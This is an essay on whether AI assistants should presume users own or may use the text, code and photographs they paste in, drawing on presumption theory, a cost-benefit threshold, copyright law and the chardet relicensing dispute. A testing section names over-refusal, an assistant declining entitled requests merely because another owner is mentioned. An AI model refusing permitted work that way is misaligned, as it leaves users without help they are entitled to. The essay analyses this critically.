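# Presuming That Users Have Rights Over the Text and Images They Give an AI Assistant

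## Pasted material that comes with no word about whose it is

People often paste an essay, a contract or a block of code into an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, or upload a photograph, and ask for a correction, a summary, a translation or a new version. Many of them make the request without an authority claim, meaning that they don't say who made the material, who owns it or who agreed to its use.

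When a user doesn't say whose material they have pasted, one option is for the assistant to presume that the user has authority over it. This means acting as if the user is entitled to have the requested thing done to the material, through authorship, ownership, permission or a legal exception, until there is sufficient reason to think otherwise. Developers mostly tell their assistants to presume this.

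The presumption will sometimes be wrong. The user may have copied an essay from a stranger, and copyright law gives authors considerable control over who copies and adapts their work. A document may also contain facts about people who never agreed to its circulation, and privacy law can give those people claims. But an assistant that asked for proof every time would annoy or turn away many people who only wanted help with their own writing.

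### Four cases

A user pastes in an essay with no name on it and types "make this better". The writer may be the user, the user's daughter, a job applicant whose sample the user has to edit, or a stranger whose essay the user found online and means to hand in as coursework.

Another user pastes a long directory of names and phone numbers that lost its columns in copying, and wants it as a spreadsheet. The user might be the secretary of a tennis club, or a salesman who is leaving his firm and taking the client list with him. The people listed matter more here than whoever typed the list.

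A user might ask the assistant to brighten and tidy a party photograph of two people. The user could be either of them or neither, and someone else may have taken it. The request can therefore involve four people: the user, the photographer and the two guests.

Finally, a programmer pastes a source file and asks for a rewrite. Unlike the essay, the file includes a statement about ownership. Its licence header, a block of comments at the top, names another programmer as the copyright owner and sets out the terms on which others may use the code. Those terms may permit the rewrite.

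All four requests are transformations, tasks that rework material the user supplied. None of them looks suspicious on its face.

### How a user may stand to the material

There are at least five relations a user can have to the thing in the message.

- The user may be its author, the person who wrote the essay or the code or took the photograph.
- The user may be the rights holder, the person or body that owns the copyright. Author and rights holder are often the same person, but an employer may own what a staff programmer writes, and an author may have sold the rights.
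- The user may have permission. The rights holder may have agreed in an email or a contract, or in a public licence like the one at the top of the source file.
- The user may hold the material lawfully and need nobody's permission, because the copyright has run out, for instance, or because a legal exception covers the use.
- The user may hold the material, or be using it, in breach of a right or a confidence. The breach can lie in how the user got the material, in the pasting itself, or in what the user wants made of it.

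Having a copy of a work establishes none of these, since it is different from owning the copyright.

A user can also have several relations to the same text at once. A consultant who wrote a report, sold the copyright to the client and promised to keep the contents secret is the author but not the rights holder, and she may breach a confidence by pasting her own sentences into a chatbot. If she were asked whose the report is, "I wrote it" would be true, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that she holds the copyright or is free to share the contents. Authority also depends on the task. A student may well be entitled to a summary of a textbook chapter for revision, but that does not entitle the student to publish a reworded version.

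The interests of the people whom the material describes or shows are separate from the question of who owns it. A guest who appears in the party photograph may object to its use even if someone else owns every right in it, and may have no right to copy it. The people listed in the directory are third parties, meaning people other than the user and the provider (the company that builds or runs the assistant). They have the same interest in where their phone numbers end up even if the club secretary compiled the list herself.

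In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges between GPT models and users who had agreed to share them. They found that users who wanted help with their correspondence often pasted in private emails and text messages verbatim, especially ones about work and money. The other person in an email exchange wrote part of it and usually doesn't know that the user has shared it with a chatbot.

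### What reaches the assistant

When someone copies a passage out of a word processor, the file's author field, revision history and folder name normally don't come with it. The pasted text carries only what the passage itself contains, which may include a byline, a copyright line, an email signature or the word "confidential". An uploaded document may also include its file name and some properties, depending on how the provider processes it.

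The loss can go further with photographs. Cameras and editing programs write metadata into an image file: the date, the device, and sometimes the place and the photographer's name. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide for developers on sending pictures to Claude, says the model receives none of this metadata. OpenAI's developer guide says its models process neither metadata nor original file names. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says the same of ChatGPT, where a user can also paste a picture straight from the clipboard. An assistant that can run code might still be able to read the metadata from an uploaded file, if the file has kept it, but the model does not get it from looking at the picture.

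That leaves the pixels, and not always all of them. Both companies shrink large images before the model analyses them. By Anthropic's figures, a picture 3,840 pixels wide comes down to 1,456 on its standard models and to 2,576 on the newer ones, and the guide warns that resizing can make text less legible. A photographer's credit in small type along the bottom edge is the sort of text that could go. The same guide states that Claude refuses to name people in images and cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. So Claude could not match a face in the party photograph to a name, and could not establish from the pixels that there had ever been a photographer. (Claude does not edit images in any case; OpenAI's image models do.)

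The conversation is the remaining source. Earlier messages may include the coursework instructions, or a remark about a client, or the possessive "my".

Hardly any of these clues can settle the user's relation to the material, because nearly all of them can appear under more than one relation. An unsigned essay followed by "make this better" looks the same whether it comes from its writer, an editor with permission or a plagiarist. The essay may not have a human writer at all. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) found that students who asked ChatGPT to review a text were not necessarily revising their own work. Some participants had ChatGPT generate an essay and then sent it back with instructions for a rewrite.

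A name in the text is of limited help, because the assistant often cannot tell whether it is the user's. Mireshghallah and colleagues print an example of Java code whose opening comment gives an author and a corporate email address (they altered the details). The person who pasted it could be that engineer, a colleague with every right to work on the file, or someone outside the company who should not have it. A licence header adds the terms of use, but the file doesn't show whether this user has kept to them or has a separate agreement with the owner. Watermarks appear on a photographer's own proofs and also on previews that people take from picture agencies without permission. Most private writing carries no notice of any kind, so the assistant can infer very little from the absence of one. A user who says "my essay" may have written it or may have to mark it.

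The clues are still some evidence. A header in another person's name makes it less likely that the user wrote the code, and a user who mentions finding the directory on a former employer's server gives the assistant much more reason to doubt that they have rights to it. Without a statement that explicit, though, several histories could have produced the same message, and the assistant has to guess which one did.

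### How often people paste material in

Users very often give AI assistants existing material to work on, at least when that material is text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. It took one message from each and used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories, without any researcher reading them. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while the total volume grew more than fivefold. The study classified about two-thirds of the writing messages as requests to modify text that the user had supplied.

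The two-thirds figure is probably too high. It combines three categories: editing or critiquing provided text, translation, and generating arguments or summaries. But the sorting model's instructions define the third category as covering topics "not provided in detail by the user", and one of the examples is a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which is new writing. Editing made up 10.6% of all messages and translation 4.5%, against 28.1% for writing as a whole, so the share without the third category is about 54%.

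The data support nothing more precise than "around half", because the count has errors in both directions. The examples for translation include a question about how to say "Happy Birthday" in Hindi, where the user has supplied nothing that anybody owns. But a request to reply to a pasted email may well have been classified as personal writing, which the count leaves out. The sorting was also imprecise. On 149 test messages, the model's choice of broad topic matched the human majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect), though the human raters agreed with each other less, at 0.47, and most of the model's mistakes were between two topics other than writing.

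Consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Roughly an eighth of those, or a little over 300 million a day, asked for changes to existing text. This figure counts messages rather than documents, so someone who pastes one essay and asks for six rounds of changes is counted six times.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) gives a smaller and more recent count, from an experiment in which a hundred people wrote short stories and could use an AI tool. Of their 357 requests to the tool, 38% were for editing and another 30% were for whole stories, so the tool had presumably written some of the text they wanted edited.

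The writing figures don't cover the directory, the photograph or the source file, and the evidence on those is thinner. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in the sample that Chatterji and colleagues used, and data analysis for 0.4%, but these figures don't separate code or data that users brought from code they wanted written from scratch. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) has newer numbers for multimedia, which made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, and describes it as the fastest-growing use. Multimedia here includes creating, analysing and retrieving media of all kinds, so the share that involves editing users' photographs is unknown. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, counts only accounts that individuals generally manage and leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding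 agent. OpenAI cautions that this probably underrepresents business and technical use, and business and technical users are the most likely to paste an employer's documents or somebody else's licensed code.

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran an automatic detector over about five thousand WildChat conversations and found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. The conversations are old by now, having involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detector also counted organisations' names and could not distinguish the user's own details from another person's. The researchers tried to label quoted emails and messages as a separate category but dropped it because too many of the labels failed a manual check.

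None of these studies measured how many users wrote, owned or had permission to use what they pasted, and the wording of the largest one can make this easy to miss. Chatterji and colleagues sometimes refer to text "provided by the user" and sometimes to "user text", and the examples they gave the sorting model for the editing category include "my essay" and "my article". The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* later described the finding as users asking ChatGPT to modify, edit or translate "their own text". The study had counted the people who supplied a text, but none of its 24 categories recorded who wrote it.

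## What it means to presume rights, and when a presumption is justified

An assistant therefore has to respond without knowing whether the user has authority over the material, and without a good estimate of how often users do. Presumptions are meant for situations like this. Lawyers and philosophers worked on them long before AI assistants existed, and their most common example is the presumption of innocence.

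### The structure of a presumption

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric, held that a presumption "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, trace most modern theories back to him. They note that Whately expressly denied that a presumption means a preponderance of probability. In his view it settles who has to produce reasons, namely the person who disputes the thing presumed. One of his own examples was that we should presume people to have a right to the property in their possession. (That example carries over poorly to a pasted essay, since any number of people can have a copy of the same text.)

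The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the idea a more exact form in "On Presumption" (1983). Her rule connects two claims, p and q. *Legal Argumentation Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* reproduces her wording: once p is the case, a person shall "proceed as if q were true", unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that q is false. She called this exception the rebuttal clause.

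When a user supplies material and makes a request without claiming authority over the material, a presumption rule would let an AI assistant presume that the user has that authority for the task. On Ullmann-Margalit's account, as Godden and Walton report it, reasoning from such a rule establishes only that the assistant may presume the user has authority, not that the user has it.

She also limited presumptions to cases where information is missing or conflicting and someone has to act anyway. A person with no decision to make can suspend judgement, as Chatterji and colleagues did when they sorted a million chat messages into categories and left open who wrote the pasted text. An assistant has to respond, and it treats the user differently depending on whether it sends an edited essay, a refusal or a question.

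A presumption also differs from a rule with exceptions, as Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) explain in *Second-Order Decisions*. Suppose a developer wrote the rule "edit the text, except where the user has no right to it". An assistant that couldn't tell whether the exception applied would have no justification for either editing or declining. With a presumption, it can edit now, and stop or reconsider if it learns that the user has no right to the text. The rule and the presumption are equivalent only when the assistant already knows whether the user has that right.

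### Belief, good intentions and permission

Someone can presume something without believing it. Bodlović (2019), in *What determines the strength of practical and cognitive presumptions?*, points out that an accusation is, if anything, evidence of guilt, because people seldom face charges without some reason. Courts still presume innocence. Similarly, an assistant could think there is a 40% chance that an essay belongs to somebody else and still correct its spelling.

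The assistant can't state the presumption as fact. If it corrects the spelling in a user's essay and the user later asks for a letter confirming that the essay is their original work, the assistant needs evidence of that, and its earlier decision to correct the spelling isn't evidence.

Philosophers disagree about how far presuming is a practical matter. Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, argues that it is partly practical and partly an attitude towards the evidence. When Henry Morton Stanley greeted the man he had been looking for in central Africa, he had good grounds for taking him to be Livingstone, did so, and was ready to hear that he was wrong. Engel holds that anyone who presumes something anticipates that the presumption may fail. If he is right, an assistant that ignores every later clue about ownership is no longer presuming, because it treats the question as settled.

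Presuming that a user has rights over material is also different from assuming that the user means well. A parent who copies a stranger's photograph from a website for a school newsletter means no harm but may have no right to use it. A man may own the copyright in a photograph he took of a former partner and upload it to humiliate her. An assistant therefore needs to consider intentions and authority separately, because evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

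Fred Kauffeld's account of presumption, which Godden and Walton discuss, brings the two closer together. He thinks that to presume something is to rely on another person to have made it true, because that person would otherwise face blame or punishment. This fits AI services quite well, since a user who accepts the terms of service usually gives a warranty, a contractual promise that they have the rights needed for what they upload. But Godden and Walton object with the case of a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn and tends to oversleep. His officers are entitled to expect him to raise it, even though they'd be foolish to predict that he will. Similarly, a warranty gives the provider grounds for complaint if the user had no rights, but it is poor evidence that the user had them.

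A presumption also does not give the user permission. Only the rights holder, or someone acting for the rights holder, can license a use of the work, and an assistant's decision to go ahead does not change what the user may lawfully do. A presumption ends when new evidence defeats it, whereas a permission lasts until it expires or the person who gave it withdraws it.

### What can justify a presumption

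An assistant needs some presumption because it has to act, but that need doesn't determine which one. It could also act if it presumed that every user had stolen the material. Ullmann-Margalit saw this problem and, as Godden and Walton report, required a further epistemic, moral or procedural justification for favoring one presumption over another.

The epistemic ground for a presumption is that it is likely to be true. After seven years of unexplained absence, a missing person is probably dead, and the law presumes so. Bodlović points out that this probability alone doesn't explain the rule, which exists so that the heirs can divide the estate. For pasted text, the likelihood itself is uncertain. Most people who ask for help with a cover letter are probably entitled to that help, but this is a guess.

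The moral justification for a presumption is usually that one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An AI assistant can err by helping a user who has no authority over the material or by refusing one who does, and which error is worse depends heavily on what the user wants done.

Procedural grounds concern how a process ought to run, and here they may count against the user. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe default rules in contract law that place the burden on whichever party can more easily supply the missing information. The user nearly always knows more than the assistant about where a document came from, so there is a case for presuming that users lack authority, which would push them to explain themselves. But honest users would spend time on explanations, as they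 would under any system of asking, and dishonest users could get around the presumption by typing "I wrote it".

These grounds can conflict, and then they have to be weighed against each other. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest judging a strategy by the effort it takes and the number and size of the mistakes it produces. The web page *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* excerpts a passage from 2000 in which the writer defends a presumption by arguing that following it leads to better results in the long run than following the opposite one. Both ideas can be expressed in simple arithmetic.

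### A threshold for helping

The calculation compares the expected loss from helping with the expected loss from refusing. It uses four quantities:

- u is the probability that the user lacks authority for this task.
- h is the harm that occurs if the user lacks authority and gets what they want.
- a is the share of that harm which the assistant's help adds, from 0 (it would all have happened anyway) to 1 (none of it would have).
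- r is the loss from refusing a user who was entitled to help.

Helping goes wrong only when the user lacks authority. That happens with probability u and adds a·h of harm, so the expected loss from helping is u·a·h. Refusing goes wrong only when the user was entitled, which happens with probability 1 − u, so the expected loss from refusing is (1 − u)·r. Helping is the better choice when

u·a·h < (1 − u)·r

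and moving the terms in u to one side gives

u < r / (r + a·h).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The units don't matter, because multiplying both r and h by ten leaves it unchanged.

The figures in the next two examples are illustrative. First, a user asks the assistant to proofread an unsigned essay. Refusing an entitled user does 1 unit of harm. If the essay is a stranger's and the user hands it in as coursework, the harm is 5. But the user could hand it in uncorrected anyway, so proofreading adds only a twentieth of that harm. Second, a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for a sexualised version. To have authority here, the user needs the consent of the person pictured, which owning the photograph doesn't provide. Refusing an entitled user again does 1 unit of harm. Without consent, the harm is 100, and the assistant adds all of it because it creates the new picture.

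| Request | r | h | a | Threshold for u | Expected loss from helping if u is 10% | Expected loss from refusing if u is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread an essay | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.025 | 0.9 |
| Sexualise a photograph of a real person | 1 | 100 | 1 | about 1% | 10 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, the assistant should proofread the essay unless it is more than 80% likely that the user lacks authority. It should refuse the picture unless it is about 99% sure that the user has authority. The last two columns set u at 10% for both requests, and the better choice is still to proofread the essay and refuse the picture.

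No single threshold works for both tasks. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would make the sexualised picture even if there were a 79% chance that the person had not consented, accepting an expected loss of 79 to avoid one of 0.21. With a threshold of 1%, it would refuse to help a user with an essay because of a 2% chance that it was someone else's, accepting an expected loss of 0.98 to avoid one of 0.005. The presumption therefore has to depend on the task as well as on the user and the material.

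The threshold also determines what counts as "sufficient reason" in the rebuttal clause. Suppose u starts at 10% for a source file, and a header in another person's name is three times as common among users without authority as among users with it. Finding such a header changes the odds that the user lacks authority from 1:9 to 3:9, so u rises to 25%. The presumption then survives for a task with an 80% threshold but not for one with a 10% threshold. This agrees with Ullmann-Margalit's view that the evidence needed to rebut a presumption depends on the presumption's strength. Godden and Walton add that rebutting a presumption does not prove the opposite, so an assistant that stops presuming the user has authority has not shown that the user lacks it.

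### Objections to the rule

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody has measured u. This matters less when the threshold is near one end of the scale, because the decision depends only on whether u is above or below it. Someone could guess 5% or 50% for the essay and reach the same decision. But many requests have thresholds in the middle. If turning the pasted directory into a spreadsheet had a harm of 10 and the assistant added three-tenths of it, the threshold would be 25%. A developer who guessed that 15% of such users lacked authority would help, another who guessed 35% would refuse, and there are no published data to show which of them was right.

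The other quantities are also matters of judgement. If proofreading added half the harm instead of a twentieth, the threshold for the essay would drop from 80% to about 29%. A developer who preferred to help could choose values that justified helping. The value of a is especially easy to abuse, because a provider can always argue that a user it refused would have gone to a competitor, so its help added little. If every provider reasoned like this, each could excuse itself for a harm that all of them made possible. A better test is what would happen if every comparable service followed the same policy. For the sexualised photograph, the answer makes little difference, since even halving the value of a raises the threshold to only about 2%.

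The value of u also changes once a policy is in place. A service that becomes known for editing any photograph without questions will attract people whom other services have turned away, and the share of its users without authority will rise. An estimate from before the policy could then be much too low.

A further problem is that the people who bear the losses can't all complain. A user who is refused is in the conversation and can object or cancel a subscription, but the author of the essay and the woman in the photograph usually don't know that the conversation took place. The formula counts a unit of harm to them the same as a unit of loss to the user, but the provider supplies the estimates, and it hears mostly from users. If it put the harm of the sexualised picture at 10 when the true figure was 100, it would use a threshold of 9% instead of 1%. The provider can partly correct this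 by estimating h from what authors and people pictured report, and by using the higher figure where reports are scarce. Even a correct estimate doesn't answer the objection that these people never agreed to bear a risk for the convenience of strangers.

That complaint leads to the deepest objection, which is that rights should not be traded against convenience at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps". Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit read him as describing very strong presumptions that only a particular kind of reason can rebut. On this reading, the woman's consent could justify the sexualised picture, but other people's enjoyment could not, however great it was. The formula doesn't restrict which kinds of reason count. It reached the right answer in the example above only because the benefit happened to be small. If entitled users valued these pictures enough to make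 r equal to 200, the threshold would rise to 67%, and the assistant would make the picture even when she had more likely than not refused.

Defenders of the formula can reply that an absolute ban on risking anyone's rights would be unworkable, because the chance that a user lacks authority is never exactly zero and even proofreading would be ruled out. Refusals also affect people who do have rights, including authors who want help with their own books. When nobody knows who holds the right, the assistant can't work out what to do from the right's importance alone.

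The reply works for proofreading but not for the sexualised photograph, where the assistant itself would commit a grave wrong. A sensible position is to require consent for a small class of requests, whatever the benefit, and to use the formula for the rest. Which requests belong in that class is a moral question that can't be settled by the formula.

### Wrong about the facts, or indifferent to them

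Suppose an assistant reformats a client list that a salesman has taken from his former employer. The assistant may have misread good evidence that the list didn't belong to the salesman. It may have had no such evidence, in which case the presumption worked as intended but led to a mistake, as any presumption sometimes will. Or the assistant may give no weight to the interests of the employer and the clients, so that it would have reformatted the list whoever owned it.

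A misreading is an error about u, while indifference is an error of value that amounts to setting h at or near zero. An assistant's "values" here are the weights its conduct gives to different people's interests. If h is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no evidence about ownership can make a difference. We can't tell the two errors apart from a single response to a request without an authority claim, because the assistant finishes the spreadsheet in both cases.

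The way to separate them is to state the ownership plainly and see whether the conduct changes. A tester could send the same directory several times, each time asking for a spreadsheet of contacts for use at a new firm, and vary only the sentence about where it came from:

- The user gives no source.
- The user compiled the list, and the people on it agreed to this use.
- The list belongs to a former employer, which has agreed in writing to this use, as have the people on it.
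- The list belongs to a former employer, which has told the user to delete it.

An assistant that gives the right weight to other people's interests should help when the user reports permission, whoever owns the list, and should decline or at least object when the employer has demanded deletion. If it helps with the unexplained list but declines once the user admits the employer's demand, the earlier help came from its view of the facts or from the presumption. If it produces the same spreadsheet every time, the likely fault is in its values. An assistant that refuses as soon as anyone mentions a former employer, even one that has agreed, is reacting to another owner's name, not checking whether the user has authority. It will over-refuse, declining requests that users were entitled to make.

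A user's admission that they were told to delete a list is the useful part of the test because users have little reason to invent it. A user who says "I wrote this" may be lying, so an assistant could reasonably keep some doubt.

The tester should choose a request where the assistant's help adds serious harm. Proofreading is a poor choice because, with the figures above, it adds only a quarter of a unit of harm even when the user certainly lacks authority, so helping anyway would show little indifference. The tester should also run each version many times, since a model's answers to the same message can vary, and check that the model has registered the sentence about ownership.

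Even then, the assistant might change its conduct because it was trained to react to words like "delete", so the tester should try several wordings. Asking the assistant whose list it is would not replace the test, because an assistant can reasonably doubt a user's authority and still act on the presumption.

The two errors need different fixes. An assistant that misreads evidence may do better with more context, such as the file name or earlier messages. More context won't help an assistant that makes the same spreadsheet after the user has admitted that the employer wants the list deleted. Its developer would have to train or instruct it to give more weight to the interests of the employer and the clients.

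## Having a copy, owning the work and being allowed to use it

A user's authority over pasted material depends partly on copyright. WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1979), the main international treaty on the subject, bars member countries from requiring registration or any other formality as a condition of protecting one another's authors. An essay therefore has copyright as soon as it is written down, even without a name or copyright notice. The writer is normally the first owner, though in the US and the UK an employer usually owns what staff write as part of their jobs.

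The same rule applies to photographs. In 1884 the US Supreme Court treated a photographer as the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the scene. By that reasoning, the person who took the party photograph is probably its first owner, even if they used a guest's phone.

Owning a copyright is distinct from owning an object that contains the work. Under section 202 of the US Copyright Act, reprinted in Justia's *Ownership of copyright as distinct from ownership of material object* (2024), transferring the object doesn't by itself convey any rights in the work. Someone who receives a letter owns the paper, but the writer still owns the copyright in the words. Similarly, someone who downloads an essay or receives it by email has rights over the text only if the copyright owner or the law grants them.

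### Whom the law presumes to be the author

Courts often don't know who wrote something either, so copyright law provides presumptions. Under Article 15 of the Berne Convention, if an author's name appears on a work in the usual manner, courts must treat that person as the author, with the right to sue for infringement, unless someone proves otherwise. If an anonymous work carries a publisher's name, the publisher may act for the author. Neither rule helps a person who has a copy of an unsigned, unpublished essay, because it carries neither name.

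Registration can also raise a presumption in the United States. Under section 410(c) of the Copyright Act, which GovInfo publishes, a certificate of registration is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are true, which suffices unless the other side rebuts it. This applies if the owner registered the work before its first publication or within five years after. If the owner registered later, the court decides how much weight to give the certificate. According to the legislative notes in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), the time limit exists because the stated facts are likely to be less reliable the longer someone waits to register. Under the model jury instructions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, anyone who claims infringement must show that they own the copyright.

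Neither presumption depends on who has a copy, so an assistant that presumes a user has rights over a text because they have a copy of it is presuming something that copyright law does not.

The contrast has limits, because lawmakers designed these presumptions to settle who may sue, not who may have a text proofread. An assistant would also find them hard to apply, since it often can't tell whether the name on a text is the user's.

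People are allowed to do a good deal with works they don't own, which is a better reason to presume in the user's favour than the fact that the user has a copy.

### Uses that need no ownership

Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner. Under the Berne Convention these include reproducing, translating, and adapting or otherwise altering a work, and national laws add others, such as distributing copies to the public. Reading a work is not a reserved act, and neither is using the facts and ideas in it, since copyright protects the way an author has expressed them.

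Each legal system also has exceptions that let people do some of the reserved acts without permission. US law has a general one, fair use, under which courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. The EU's 2001 copyright directive lists specific exceptions, most of them optional for member states. The UK allows "fair dealing" for named purposes, including private study, non-commercial research, quotation and parody.

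| Task | Exclusive right it may touch | Possible exception: US | Possible exception: EU | Possible exception: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reproduction, or adaptation if the summary is close to the original | Fair use | Private copying, quotation | Private study, non-commercial research |
| Quoting | Reproduction | Fair use | Quotation | Quotation, criticism or review |
| Proofreading | Reproduction, alteration | Fair use | Private copying | Private study |
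| Translating | Translation or adaptation | Fair use | Varies by country | Private study, non-commercial research |
| Repeating in full | Reproduction | Fair use, less often | Private copying | Private study, mostly for short works |
| Adapting for publication | Adaptation, reproduction, distribution | Fair use, if the purpose is different enough | Parody, caricature, pastiche | Parody, caricature, pastiche |

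Keeping the result private helps the user in all three systems, but it isn't a complete defence. The US has no general exemption for private use. The UK introduced a narrow one for personal copies in 2014, and the High Court quashed it the following year. In the EU, member states may let individuals make copies for private, non-commercial purposes if rights holders receive fair compensation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that this exception doesn't cover copies made from an unlawful source. It therefore depends on how the user got the material, which the assistant usually can't see. The court held in 2022 that a private copy may be stored on a cloud provider's server, but that case didn't involve a service that rewrites what it receives.

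**Summarising** usually carries the least risk, because a short summary in new words takes mainly facts and ideas. But US law lists abridgements among the derivative works that only the owner may authorise, and in 1993 a US appeals court found that a book infringed copyright by retelling episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in great detail. Publishing a summary detailed enough to replace the original would probably need permission.

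**Quoting** is the use the Berne Convention protects most firmly. Member countries must permit quotation, provided that the work has lawfully reached the public, the quotation is compatible with fair practice, and its length doesn't exceed what the purpose justifies. The user must also give the source, and the author's name if it appears there. A user can therefore publish a fair quotation from a book. The quotation exceptions in the EU and the UK don't cover a private email, because it hasn't lawfully reached the public. In the US, a work's being unpublished counts against fair use but doesn't rule it out.

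**Proofreading** a text reproduces nearly all of it. Often the user doesn't need a copyright exception, because a friend who sends a draft and asks for comments has implicitly agreed to some corrections. When nobody has agreed, a private correction does little damage to the market for the work, which favours fair use in the US. British law is less permissive if the user isn't studying the text. Proofreading a work doesn't give the user a right to publish it.

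Translating a text for oneself is easier to defend than publishing the translation. German copyright law generally lets people adapt or translate a work but requires the author's consent before they publish or exploit the result. British law treats a translation as an adaptation, though fair dealing may cover someone who needs it for private study. Publishing a translation normally needs permission in all three systems. The translator may gain copyright in the new version, but the Berne Convention leaves the original author's copyright intact.

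**Repeating a work in full** can mean typing out a novel or turning a scanned article into plain text. An exception for quotation will rarely cover this because the user takes the whole work. A copy for private use may be lawful in many EU countries, and it may be fair use in the US, where the Supreme Court allowed home viewers to record whole television programmes to watch later. Publishing the full text needs a licence unless the copyright has expired, which generally happens 70 years after the author's death in the EU and the UK.

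**Adapting a work for publication** is the riskiest of the six. A parody may qualify in all three systems, but a new version that serves the same purpose as the original usually won't. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the court held that the licensed use had substantially the same purpose as her photograph. An assistant that restyles somebody's photograph for a magazine cover would raise a similar problem.

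An author may also have moral rights, which are separate from the right to exploit the work. Under the Berne Convention, authors who have sold their copyright can still claim authorship and object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. In countries that fully protect these rights, the consultant who sold her report to a client could object if the client had an assistant distort it and then published it under her name.

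Some material isn't protected by copyright. The directory of names and numbers may not be, since the US Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that an ordinary alphabetical telephone directory wasn't original enough to qualify. The salesman's employer might be able to claim the separate database right that the EU and the UK give to collections that took substantial investment to assemble. In either case, the employer's stronger complaint is probably that the list was confidential.

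Most of these distinctions depend on what the user does after the conversation. A request for a translation may be identical whether the result stays in a student's notes or appears in a magazine. This is a reason to presume authority for tasks that are lawful for most private users, but a much weaker one when the user asks for a full text that is ready to publish.

### The source file with a licence header

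The licence in the source file's header determines what the programmer may do with the file. If it is the MIT licence, the programmer may use, copy, change, publish and sell the code, as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with all copies or substantial portions of it. The assistant can safely rewrite such a file, and the main mistake to avoid is leaving out the header.

The file might instead have a copyleft licence, which grants the right to use, modify and redistribute a program on condition that derived works keep the same terms (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026, *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*). The GNU General Public License (GPL) applies this condition when someone distributes copies, and the GNU AGPL extends it to software that people use over a network. The GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL),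 intended for libraries, lets other programs use a library on different terms but still covers modified versions of the library. A programmer who rewrites GPL code and keeps it private hasn't broken the licence, but one who distributes the new version under incompatible terms may have.

If a program's header reserves all rights, there is less reason to presume that the user may change it. Even then, US law lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it where that is an essential step in using it. EU and UK law let a lawful user correct errors unless a contract prevents this.

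Even when an open-source header names another programmer, the licence below the name is evidence that the user may change the file. An assistant that refused whenever it saw someone else's copyright notice would wrongly refuse to edit most open-source code.

The hard case is a programmer who wants a rewrite to escape the licence. Copyright protects code but not the function it performs, so anyone may write a new program that does the same thing. The traditional precaution is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team, which never sees the original code, writes the new program from that specification. Moumoula and colleagues cite *Computer Associates v. Altai*, in which a US court held that a rewrite produced this way did not infringe. The court compared the two programs only after filtering out elements dictated by efficiency or outside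 constraints. When a programmer pastes the original file into an assistant, there is no clean room, because the model that writes the new code has the original code in its input.

#### The chardet dispute

In March 2026 this problem caused a public quarrel over chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the background. Mark Pilgrim wrote the library and published it in 2006 under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard, who later maintained it for more than a decade, wanted it in Python's standard library, but the licence prevented that. In 2021 he wrote that he had no real way to change the licence. He then used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite the library completely and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence.

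Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this. He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because its makers had "ample exposure" to the original. Blanchard agreed that the people who wrote the new code had not been strictly separated from those who knew the old code. But he called clean-room procedure "a means to an end, not the end itself", and argued that he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

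Blanchard measured similarity with JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that the maximum similarity between the new release and the one before it was 1.29%, compared with about 80% to 93% for other releases. Blanchard also said that he had started in an empty repository, without access to the old source tree, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

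Willison leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate, but he listed several complications. Claude had consulted one file from the old codebase, a list of character sets and their properties. Its training data also very likely included chardet, though nobody outside Anthropic could confirm this. Blanchard had kept the library's name, so a rewrite presented as independent looked like the next version of the old library.

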